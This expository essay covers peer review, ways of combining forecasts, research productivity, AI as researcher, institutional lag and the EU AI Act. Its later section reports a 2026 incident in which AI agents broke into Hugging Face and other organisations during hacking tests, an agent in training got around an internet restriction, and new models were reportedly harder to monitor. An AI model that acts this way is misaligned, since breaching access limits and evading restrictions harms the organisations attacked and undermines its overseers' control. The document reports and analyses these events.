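Most research can't be checked exactly, so scientists rely on publication to let others find mistakes they missed. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665. Journals did not routinely have outside experts review papers before publication until much later, and *Nature* made it a rule only in 1973.

It works less well than its reputation suggests. Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into papers and sent them to reviewers for a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average. If each reviewer independently had a 29 percent chance of spotting any given error, three reviewers together would catch

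1 − 0.71³ = 64 percent

The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone.

Replication, in which other researchers repeat the study, is a stronger check but takes far more work. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported statistically significant results, compared with only 36 percent of the replications. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the circumstances may differ. Still, these studies had all passed review, and many had influenced other research for years before anyone repeated them. Researchers gain more from new findings than from checking old ones, so most papers are never replicated.

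### Combining what different people know

Often no single person has all the information needed for a decision, and collecting it in one office would take too long. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices solve much of this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it or find substitutes. They can do this without knowing about the mine, and no planner has to work out which of them can most easily do without tin.

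Prices reflect only what buyers and sellers have reason to care about. A factory that pollutes a river pays nothing for the damage unless a law requires it to. Traders can also be wrong in the same direction, as many were about American house prices before 2008.

Averaging can combine judgments where there is no market. In 1907 Francis Galton published 787 guesses of the weight of an ox, collected at a country fair. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, although many of the guesses were far off. Averages work because people's errors partly cancel out, and simple statistics show how far this can go. If a single judge has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n judges has a typical error of

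σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging a hundred judgements reduces the typical error to a tenth of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to 55% of a single judge's, and a million judges would do hardly any better. Finding people who make different mistakes therefore soon becomes more useful than finding more people. A thousand reviewers who all consult the same AI model could easily be less accurate than ten who don't.

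Discussion can make people's errors more correlated. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked students factual questions and let some of them see the others' answers. Those students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate on average, and the students became more confident.

Forecasting tournaments have shown that organising a group well can improve on a plain average of its members' forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA had teams of researchers forecast political events, and scored each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that it beat a control group's combined forecast by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. About an hour's training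 in probability made people roughly 10 percent more accurate, and people working in teams did 23 percent better than people working alone.

The project gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then moved the average further from 50 percent. The second step makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose three forecasters start at even odds, and each has a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. Combining their evidence gives odds of (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent. If all three had read the same report, the combined probability should remain 70 percent.

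Prediction markets do some of this weighting automatically, because confident people can bet more. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) let researchers bet on whether psychology studies would replicate. The market correctly predicted 71 percent of the results, compared with 58 percent for a survey of the same people beforehand. In the IARPA tournament, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found that markets were more accurate than a simple average of forecasts but less accurate than averages with the adjustments described above.

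A small betting market can be easy to manipulate. Rothschild and Sethi found that during the last two weeks of the 2012 American presidential campaign, one trader placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney on Intrade. The trader lost nearly four million dollars, possibly to make the race look closer.

Distant questions are a bigger problem for both prediction markets and forecasting tournaments. A trader who buys a contract on an event in 2050 has to lock up money for decades, and a tournament can't score the forecast until then. Tetlock's earlier research found that when experts forecast about five years ahead, they did little better than guessing. So these methods are weakest at predicting where AI will be in thirty years, though they could help a government decide what to prepare for next year.

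### Engelbart's programme and the limits of attention

Until the middle of the twentieth century, people mostly invented these aids one at a time. In 1945, Vannevar Bush described a desk for storing and linking documents. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, asked more broadly what enables people to solve hard problems, and his *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out the first systematic programme for improving such aids together. He treated the person, their language, tools, methods and training as one system, because a change to any part could make other changes worthwhile. To show how much thought depends on tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and measured how much more slowly people wrote with it.

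Engelbart wanted his researchers to use each improvement in their own work, so that they would get better at making the next one. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing on screen. The tools spread worldwide, but the methods and training he thought equally important mostly did not, because buying a computer is easier than changing how an organisation works.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. Better tools make this shortage worse. A new information system therefore helps an organisation only if it takes in more information than it passes on.

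Scientists publish far more than any one person can read. Hanson and colleagues (2024) counted about 2.8 million articles indexed in 2022, 47 percent more than in 2016. Someone reading full-time at 120,000 words a day would finish about 15 articles of 8,000 words each, or 3,750 in a working year of 250 days. That is roughly one in 750 of those indexed in 2022. Search engines and summaries help readers choose articles, but somebody still has to understand the ones they pick.

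The same limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, explains why a trillionfold gain in calculation did not make people a trillion times better at solving problems. Suppose an insurance mathematician in 1900 spent four days a week on sums and one day choosing assumptions and judging the results. Even a machine that did the sums instantly would make her only five times as productive, because the rest of her work would still take a day.

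The calculation assumes that she keeps doing the same job, but cheap computation has also made new jobs possible. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a six-hour weather forecast he had worked out by hand. It took him weeks and was badly wrong. He estimated that 64,000 people with calculating aids would be needed to keep up with the weather. Meteorologists now get a forecast for the whole planet in a few hours, which no number of insurance mathematicians could have produced in 1900.

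These inventions made knowledge last much longer, let far more people use it and helped them carry out already specified steps much faster. They did much less to speed up understanding an unfamiliar argument, choosing a problem to work on or deciding whether to trust a result. Those tasks still take a person roughly as long as they did in de Prony's day, and every faster tool gives people more results to judge.

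## Whether new ideas are becoming harder to find

If it takes a person as long as ever to understand an argument or choose a problem, a society that wants more research has to employ more researchers. Rich countries have done this for decades without their technology advancing any faster, so each researcher now seems to contribute less to growth. Economists call that contribution research productivity, the growth in knowledge or technology per unit of research effort. For a whole economy, they usually measure technological progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain.

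### The research equation

The standard model has a single equation:

growth rate of technology = c × R^L × A^(−B)

- A is the level of technology.
- R is the number of researchers.
- L describes how much extra researchers add. At L = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. L is lower if they duplicate one another's work.
- B describes how quickly research gets harder. At B = 3, each 1 percent rise in technology makes further growth about 3 percent harder to get.
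- c is a constant for everything else that affects research, such as the quality of instruments.

If B were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If B is positive, growth slows unless R keeps rising. Growth is steady only when R^L rises as fast as A^B. If the research workforce grows at rate n and technology at rate g, this requires

L × n = B × g, so g = L × n / B

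With L = 1 and B = 3, a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technological growth of about 1.3 percent. If the workforce grows by 0.5 percent, technology grows by only about 0.2 percent.

The long-run growth rate does not depend on the constant c, so a tool that makes every researcher twice as productive leaves that rate unchanged. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a fuller model. Technology does end up 26 percent higher than it would have been without the tool (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). In the 4 percent example, growth would jump from 1.3 to 2.7 percent and still be 1.8 percent after 17 years. Over a few decades, a temporary boost like this can matter more than the long-run rate.

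### Chips, crops and medicines

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research effort as spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Chip makers have doubled the density of transistors on their chips about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has not risen.

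One possible flaw is that graduates may be less able on average now that more people go to university, which would make the rise in research effort look too large. In their *Online Appendix* (2019), Bloom and his co-authors made a rough correction by assuming that skilled wages grew 1 percent a year faster. Research productivity still fell in nearly every case:

| Area | Period | Change in research productivity per year | B |
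|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −5.2% to −8.9% | 3.8 to 6.4 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +2.3% to −2.4% | −1.7 to 1.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.5% | – |

Each crop has two figures because one measure of research effort counts only work on seeds and the other also counts work on crop protection. On the broader measure, cotton research became more productive.

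B is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. B is low for chips because their density grew by about 35 percent a year, so even a steep fall in research productivity was small by comparison.

Drug companies raised their research effort ninefold between 1970 and 2014. New drugs per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then recovered somewhat, leaving an overall fall by a factor of five. This measure counts a breakthrough and a minor addition equally. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues instead compared years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. Years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006, after rising during the decade before 1985.

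Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If each researcher always adds one bushel per acre, the percentage gain falls as yields rise. The equation gives a partial answer. With L = 1, the absolute gain per researcher is proportional to A^(1−B), so it rises with technology when B is below 1 and falls when B is above 1. By this standard, chip research became more productive, since a researcher today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971. For corn and the economy as a whole, each researcher's contribution shrank even in absolute terms.

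### Easier discoveries and longer training

One likely cause is that researchers make the easier discoveries first. The first statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, had little competition, but a new cholesterol drug has to be better than cheap pills that already work well.

Another explanation is that people have more to learn before they can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Bloom's co-author Charles Jones) described this problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). He predicted that inventors would start later, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, and he found all three trends in American patent records. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that Nobel prizewinners and other noted inventors were about eight years older when they began producing major ideas at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning.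 They did not make up for the later start by being more productive later in life.

Parts of this pattern could have other explanations. Young scientists may start late because they have to wait for jobs and grants, and teams may grow so that members can share expensive equipment. The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a better test, because it suddenly gave mathematicians elsewhere a large body of Soviet work to absorb. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) found that teams then grew more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest. The burden of knowledge predicts this difference, which waiting for jobs or sharing equipment can't easily explain.

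Specialisation limits how much each person has to learn, but it makes ideas from distant fields harder to combine. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) also lists this barrier. Better teaching or summaries might reduce the burden of knowledge, but they can't bring back easy discoveries that someone has already made.

### Ideas, firms and researchers

Patent data suggest a different explanation for slowing growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks patenting by all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also raised their output per worker faster, and this link stayed fairly steady. The decline was in growth that patents did not explain. On this evidence, the slowdown may have more to do with competition or slow adoption than with research. Asterisk's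 *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

Patents differ greatly in value, and firms may now patent things they used to keep secret. But if firms had only been filing weaker patents, the link between patents and growth should have faded too. The patent evidence seriously challenges the figure for the whole economy, but it is less of a challenge to the evidence on chips and corn, where Bloom and colleagues measured physical results. Weak competition can't easily explain why the same doubling of chip density takes 18 times as many researchers as it once did.

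Bloom and colleagues also reported steep falls in research productivity inside individual firms, but the firms they studied were listed on the stock market. Companies often go public after a period of rapid growth, which then slows while their research budgets keep rising. Measured research productivity would then fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the people best suited to research enter it first, so average ability falls as the profession expands. They estimate that this fall has been substantial and accounts for a large part of the measured decline in research productivity. The effect is temporary, because the share of workers in research can't rise forever. If selection explained half of the decline, an estimated B of 3 would correspond to a true value of 1.5, and a research workforce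 growing by 0.5 percent a year would sustain growth of about 0.3 percent instead of 0.2.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents were becoming less disruptive, meaning less likely to replace earlier work. They scored each paper by who cited it during the next five years:

score = (papers citing only it − papers citing both it and its sources) / (those two groups + papers citing only its sources)

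If five later papers cite only the new paper, three cite both it and its sources, and two cite only its sources, the score is (5 − 3)/10 = 0.2.

A paper with no references gets a disruptiveness score of 1 if anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, showed that a software bug had left 972,161 papers with this score off a chart, although the calculations still included them. Without them, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also checked 100 papers listed without references in another database and found that 93 had some. They concluded that the trend mostly reflected better record-keeping.

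Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that this other database was the problem. About a fifth of the entries they could match were not research, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* books. When they applied their critics' correction to their own data, the average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

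That decline is real but much smaller than the one reported in the *Nature* paper, which was 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. Most of the drop therefore disappeared once the analysis accounted for papers without references and other changes in how people cite.

It is also doubtful whether the score measures innovation. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) examined a 2026 study in *Science* that used a similar score to argue that older scientists are less disruptive. In that study's data, the most disruptive countries were Iraq and Nigeria, where 57.5 and 56 percent of papers had a positive score, compared with 26.9 percent in China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that this is because scientists in small or poorly funded systems cite differently.

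*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline. Three of its five authors also wrote the *Nature* paper, and the team found the studies mainly by looking for work that cited that paper or three related articles. More persuasively, some of the studies did not rely on citation data. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Exceptions include AI research, which one study found became more disruptive after 2014.

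These results don't measure research productivity directly, because the score doesn't account for effort. The most useful of them may be that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Far more scientists were producing roughly the same number of breakthroughs, which fits what Bloom and colleagues found.

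### If the number of researchers shrinks

Whatever the value of B, growth in the research equation eventually depends on how fast the research workforce grows. Between 1994 and 2015, the number of researchers in the OECD countries, China and Russia grew by a factor of 1.9, or about 3 percent a year. Populations grew much more slowly, so the increase came mostly from a larger share of people going into research.

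Jones (2021) argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that temporary gains have kept American growth well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, including rising education levels and fewer talented people ending up in the wrong jobs. He estimates that population growth alone would support growth of only about 0.3 percent a year.

A large temporary gain may still be available, because China, India and women everywhere have supplied far fewer inventors than they could. If the number of inventors quadrupled, which Bell and his co-authors thought possible for the United States, technology would eventually be 59 percent higher than it would otherwise be at B = 3.

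The outlook is worse if the population shrinks. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones showed that technology then approaches a ceiling instead of growing slowly forever. If the number of researchers falls at rate d and technology is growing at rate g today, the ceiling is

highest level / today's level = (1 + B × g / (L × d))^(1/B)

If B = 3, L = 1, technology is growing by 1 percent a year today and the research workforce shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, technology would level off at 7^(1/3), or about 1.9, times its current level.

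This ceiling hardly matters for the next few decades. With the same numbers, technology would rise by 22 percent in thirty years. It would rise by 24 percent with a constant research workforce, and by 25 percent with one that grew by 0.5 percent a year. The United Nations doesn't expect the world's population to peak until the 2080s. Over thirty years, technology's low starting rate of growth is a bigger obstacle to keeping pace with AI than a future fall in population.

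### If AI does the research

Jones also mentions that AI could assist researchers or replace them, and the equation treats these two cases very differently. Suppose the number of human researchers grows by 0.5 percent a year and the amount of research work AI can do grows by 30 percent. That is a cautious figure, given that algorithmic efficiency alone has roughly tripled each year. With L = 1 and B = 3, the steady growth rates are:

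| Role of AI | Growth in research effort | Growth in technology |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that doubles researchers' productivity once | 0.5% | 0.2%, after a temporary boost |
| Does half the work, and more AI work can partly make up for scarce human work | about 15% | about 5% |
| Replaces researchers entirely | 30% | 10% |
| Does nearly everything, but each result needs a fixed amount of human work | 0.5% | 0.2% |

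The first and last rows have the same long-run rate, even though AI does very little of the work in one and nearly all of it in the other. As long as every result needs some human work that nothing can replace, that work limits the long-run rate. The table leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own improvement.

AIs that do research might avoid some of the problems that slow human researchers. A model that has learned the literature doesn't need decades of training, so B could be lower for AI than for people. Adding more copies of a model also doesn't lower average ability, because every copy is equally able. But copies of the same model are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would lower L. At L = 0.5, the 10 percent in the table becomes 5 percent.

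Experiments could hold back growth even with unlimited AI researchers. A trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years no matter who designs it, and a breeder has to wait for corn to grow. AI research needs chips both to test new methods and to run the AI researchers. If a company replaces ten human researchers with a thousand AI researchers without adding computing power, it won't get a hundred times as many results.

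Human judgment could be another limit, at least while people choose the questions and decide which answers to trust. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites experiments in which AI made people faster at writing and coding, with the largest gains among the less skilled. It also warns that measures of output that rise with AI use may not capture the value of research to society.

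The burden of knowledge may come to matter most for the people who check AI's work. They still have to learn what a result builds on before they can judge it, and the faster AI advances a field, the more they have to learn. If AI doubled a field's pace, the field would make twenty years' worth of progress, at today's rate, during a student's ten years of training.

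## How long institutions take to respond to new technology

After researchers understand a danger, institutions still have to act on it. Institutional lag is the time between when a problem appears and when law, regulation or organisations respond effectively. This lag strongly influences whether a society can absorb the effects of AI. It can also delay outside checks, because a company may not let outsiders examine its AI systems until a law requires it.

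A typical response has five stages: people notice harm, establish its cause, agree on what to do, make rules and enforce them. The stages can overlap, and governments sometimes agree to act before scientists agree on the cause.

### Explanations of the delay

In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions usually come first and that laws, customs and organisations adapt later, a delay he called cultural lag. In American factories, machines made serious injuries much more common from about 1870, but injured workers still had to sue and prove that their employer was at fault to be compensated. States began to replace this system with compulsory compensation around 1910, about forty years later. Such lags are hard to measure because people disagree about which law would count as fully adapted.

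In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why acting earlier is difficult. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem became known as Collingridge's dilemma. He doubted that better forecasting would solve it, and recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct once they discover a mistake.

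Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant write about the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Even a law passed in time can become outdated. A 1986 American law required police to get a warrant for emails that a provider had stored for up to 180 days, but not for older ones. Storage was expensive then, and few people kept messages on a provider's computers for long. The distinction stayed in the law after people began to keep their email for decades.

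In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), Thomas Homer-Dixon argues that societies need more ideas as they become more complex, including ideas for better institutions, and that the supply can fall short when powerful groups block reform. Ogburn's lag ends once the law catches up, but Homer-Dixon's gap can keep growing if new problems appear faster than people solve the old ones. Ogburn's description would probably fit AI well if AI stopped changing for ten years, but Homer-Dixon's seems closer at AI's present speed.

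### Four responses, stage by stage

Institutions have responded to past technologies at very different speeds. The table uses American dates for petrol and drugs, and only one aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX, represents aviation safety.

| Stage | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Leaded petrol | Drug safety after thalidomide | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm noticed | 1974 (predicted), 1985 (observed) | 1924 | 1961 | October 2018 |
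| Cause established | 1987–88 | 1960s and 1970s | November 1961 | November 2018 to March 2019 |
| Action agreed | 1987 | 1970 | 1962 | March 2019 |
| Rules made | 1987, stricter in 1990 and 1992 | 1973, stricter in 1985 | 1962–63 | November 2020 |
| Enforcement largely complete | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | 1996 | 1984 | November 2020 |
| Total time | 22 to 36 years | 72 years | 23 years | 2 years |

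Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Most governments waited for proof. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded similarly low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

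Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole and before they had agreed that CFCs caused it. Agreement was easier because few companies made CFCs and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Waiting for damage still had lasting consequences, because CFCs can remain in the air for 50 to 100 years. A United Nations assessment in 2022 expected Antarctic ozone to recover only around 2066.

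The response to leaded petrol was the slowest. Oil companies began adding lead in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly, and in 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. The companies suspended sales, but resumed them after a federal committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for research into long-term effects. For roughly forty years, much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry. The lead also reached millions of people in small doses, so there were no obvious victims.

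Leaded petrol declined partly through luck. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce smog, and these cars needed unleaded petrol because lead ruined the converters. McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered Americans' IQ by an average of about 2.6 points. That is nearly as much as a couple could expect to add to their child's IQ by choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of five.

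A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Doctors identified the cause only in 1961, partly because the damage didn't appear until months after a mother took the drug. The company withdrew it in West Germany less than two weeks after a paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, told the company that he suspected the drug. Thalidomide harmed few American children because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it without better evidence of its safety. Congress had given the FDA this power in 1938, after another medicine killed about a hundred people.

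Kelsey's case is an exception to Collingridge's dilemma. She didn't know that thalidomide caused birth defects, but the law let her block it until the company proved it safe. Congress also acted unusually quickly after newspapers reported her story in July 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years on a drug bill that had stalled, and a strengthened version became law in October. The FDA then took until 1984 to finish most of its review of whether older drugs worked.

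Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Investigators soon suspected software that could push the aircraft's nose down after a faulty sensor reading. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after regulators in China and Europe had done so.

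Aviation can usually learn from accidents because a crash kills a limited number of people and leaves wreckage and flight recordings for investigators, and regulators can ground similar aircraft. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. An AI accident would resemble an air crash if the harm were limited and engineers could switch off every copy of the system. If damage built up unnoticed or copies spread beyond anyone's control, ozone depletion or leaded petrol would be a better comparison.

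These four cases also give too hopeful a picture, because people remember them for ending in rules that worked. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos in 1898, and Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, and global carbon dioxide emissions were still rising three decades later. Any such list omits problems that nobody has noticed. The successes above usually took decades, and the average response time would be longer if it included the failures.

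### Europe's AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Union has gone furthest in writing a general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before most of the public had heard of large language models. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the original plan sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Systems such as spam filters would face almost no rules, while those that could seriously harm people's safety or rights would face strict ones.

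ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the EU's AI Act. The draft law's rules depended on what a system was used for. This fitted ChatGPT badly, because people could use the same model for a poem, a job application or a medical question. Members of the European Parliament postponed a committee vote scheduled for April 2023 so that they could deal with such systems (Agence Europe, *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*). Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the Parliament's draft of June 2023 the first to take general-purpose AI fully into account. The rules for such models remained among the most disputed parts of the law until a 36-hour negotiating session in December 2023.

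Parliament approved the law by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates that followed:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most dangerous uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Power to enforce those duties |
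| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Enforcement therefore began more than five years after the proposal. In the first year after the Act entered into force, model makers had no duties under it. In the second year they had duties, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. When the Commission's enforcement powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

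The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most uses and August 2027 for products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards and missing guidance. Without it, companies would have had to meet requirements before anyone had explained in detail how to meet them. Member states also had to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, but about a year later only a few had notified the Commission of their official contact points.

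The EU passed the postponement in about nine months, finishing nine days before the original deadline. It can legislate quickly when a change is narrow and has a fixed deadline. The same package banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Public anger about such images had grown in January 2026, when users of the chatbot Grok made them in large numbers, and the ban took effect in December. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta on the ban's first day what they were doing about "nudification" apps. The victims could be identified and the cause was obvious, so officials could skip most of the argument that slowed the response to lead.

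A delay of D months allows AI to advance by a factor of

2^(D/T)

where T is the time its capability takes to double. Most high-risk duties now start 16 months late. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task AI can complete will grow about 22-fold during those 16 months. With a doubling time of 33 months, the slow pace considered earlier, it would grow by only 40 percent. Longer tasks don't make every use of AI riskier in proportion, but a delay that hardly matters under slow progress can leave the rules aimed at a very different technology under fast progress.

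### After the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 tested institutions on a much shorter timescale. AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The main responses were:

| Date | Response | Time since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role | 10 days |
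| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce a shutdown bill | 12 days |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | 5 weeks |
| 29 September | Six technology executives and President Trump sign a voluntary accord | 11 weeks |
| October | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 months |
| December or January | The Commission's planned start of formal proceedings | 5 to 6 months |
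| 1 January 2027 | New York's law on advanced AI takes effect | nearly 6 months |

People noticed the harm quickly in this case, but not in every case. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April, so some had gone undisclosed for about three months.

OpenAI's managers needed nobody else's agreement to pause or resume, so the company could pause within weeks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around an internet restriction, and OpenAI again stopped work on its most capable models. A voluntary pause can prevent immediate harm, but the company decides how long it lasts and loses money until it ends.

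The September accord took longer and has no legal force. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it relied mostly on voluntary measures, such as letting internal and external auditors assess safety. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, more than a year before the attack. The state then needed about 18 months to put it into effect, including months of negotiation over amendments.

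Congress had still not passed a comparable law in early December. The shutdown bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or stop their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in committee. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

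Other proposals moved just as slowly. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a safety bill within a week. Days later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. By then most people involved accepted that there was a problem but disagreed about the remedy, including whether federal rules should override stricter state ones.

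Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects more pressure for safety rules but notes that the scope and timing of any law remain uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

The EU already had the AI Act, but officials had to decide whether it applied. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The companies may challenge that reading in court.

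Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission can fine companies up to 3 percent of their annual sales. Publicly, it said only that it was assessing the answers to its questions. According to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it had asked how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, the next investigation could be slower than this one.

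Companies replaced their models faster than governments responded. Between the attack and the accord, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, about one every two months. At that rate, it would release eight versions during the EU's 16-month postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems.

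Some rules remain useful when a new model arrives, such as a duty to report break-ins within three days, which works equally well for any model. Rules that depend on a particular test or a list of known weaknesses become outdated much faster, because each new model may pass the old test but still fail in ways it doesn't cover.

### Why groups act more slowly than their members

*Superintelligence 5* uses shoplifting to show how a slow organisation can respond quickly. If someone steals chewing gum from a large shop, an employee can intervene at once because the company has already decided where to put staff and what they should do. Those decisions may have taken months. An organisation can respond as quickly as a person to an event it has prepared for, but an unfamiliar event requires another round of slow planning.

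Agreement takes time because several people or bodies have to reach it together. An American law normally needs the support of the House, the Senate and the president. If each supported a given bill in half of all years, independently of the others, all three would support it in only one year out of eight (0.5³ = 0.125). In reality their views are linked, since one election can change all three, but each additional body that can block a proposal tends to lengthen the wait.

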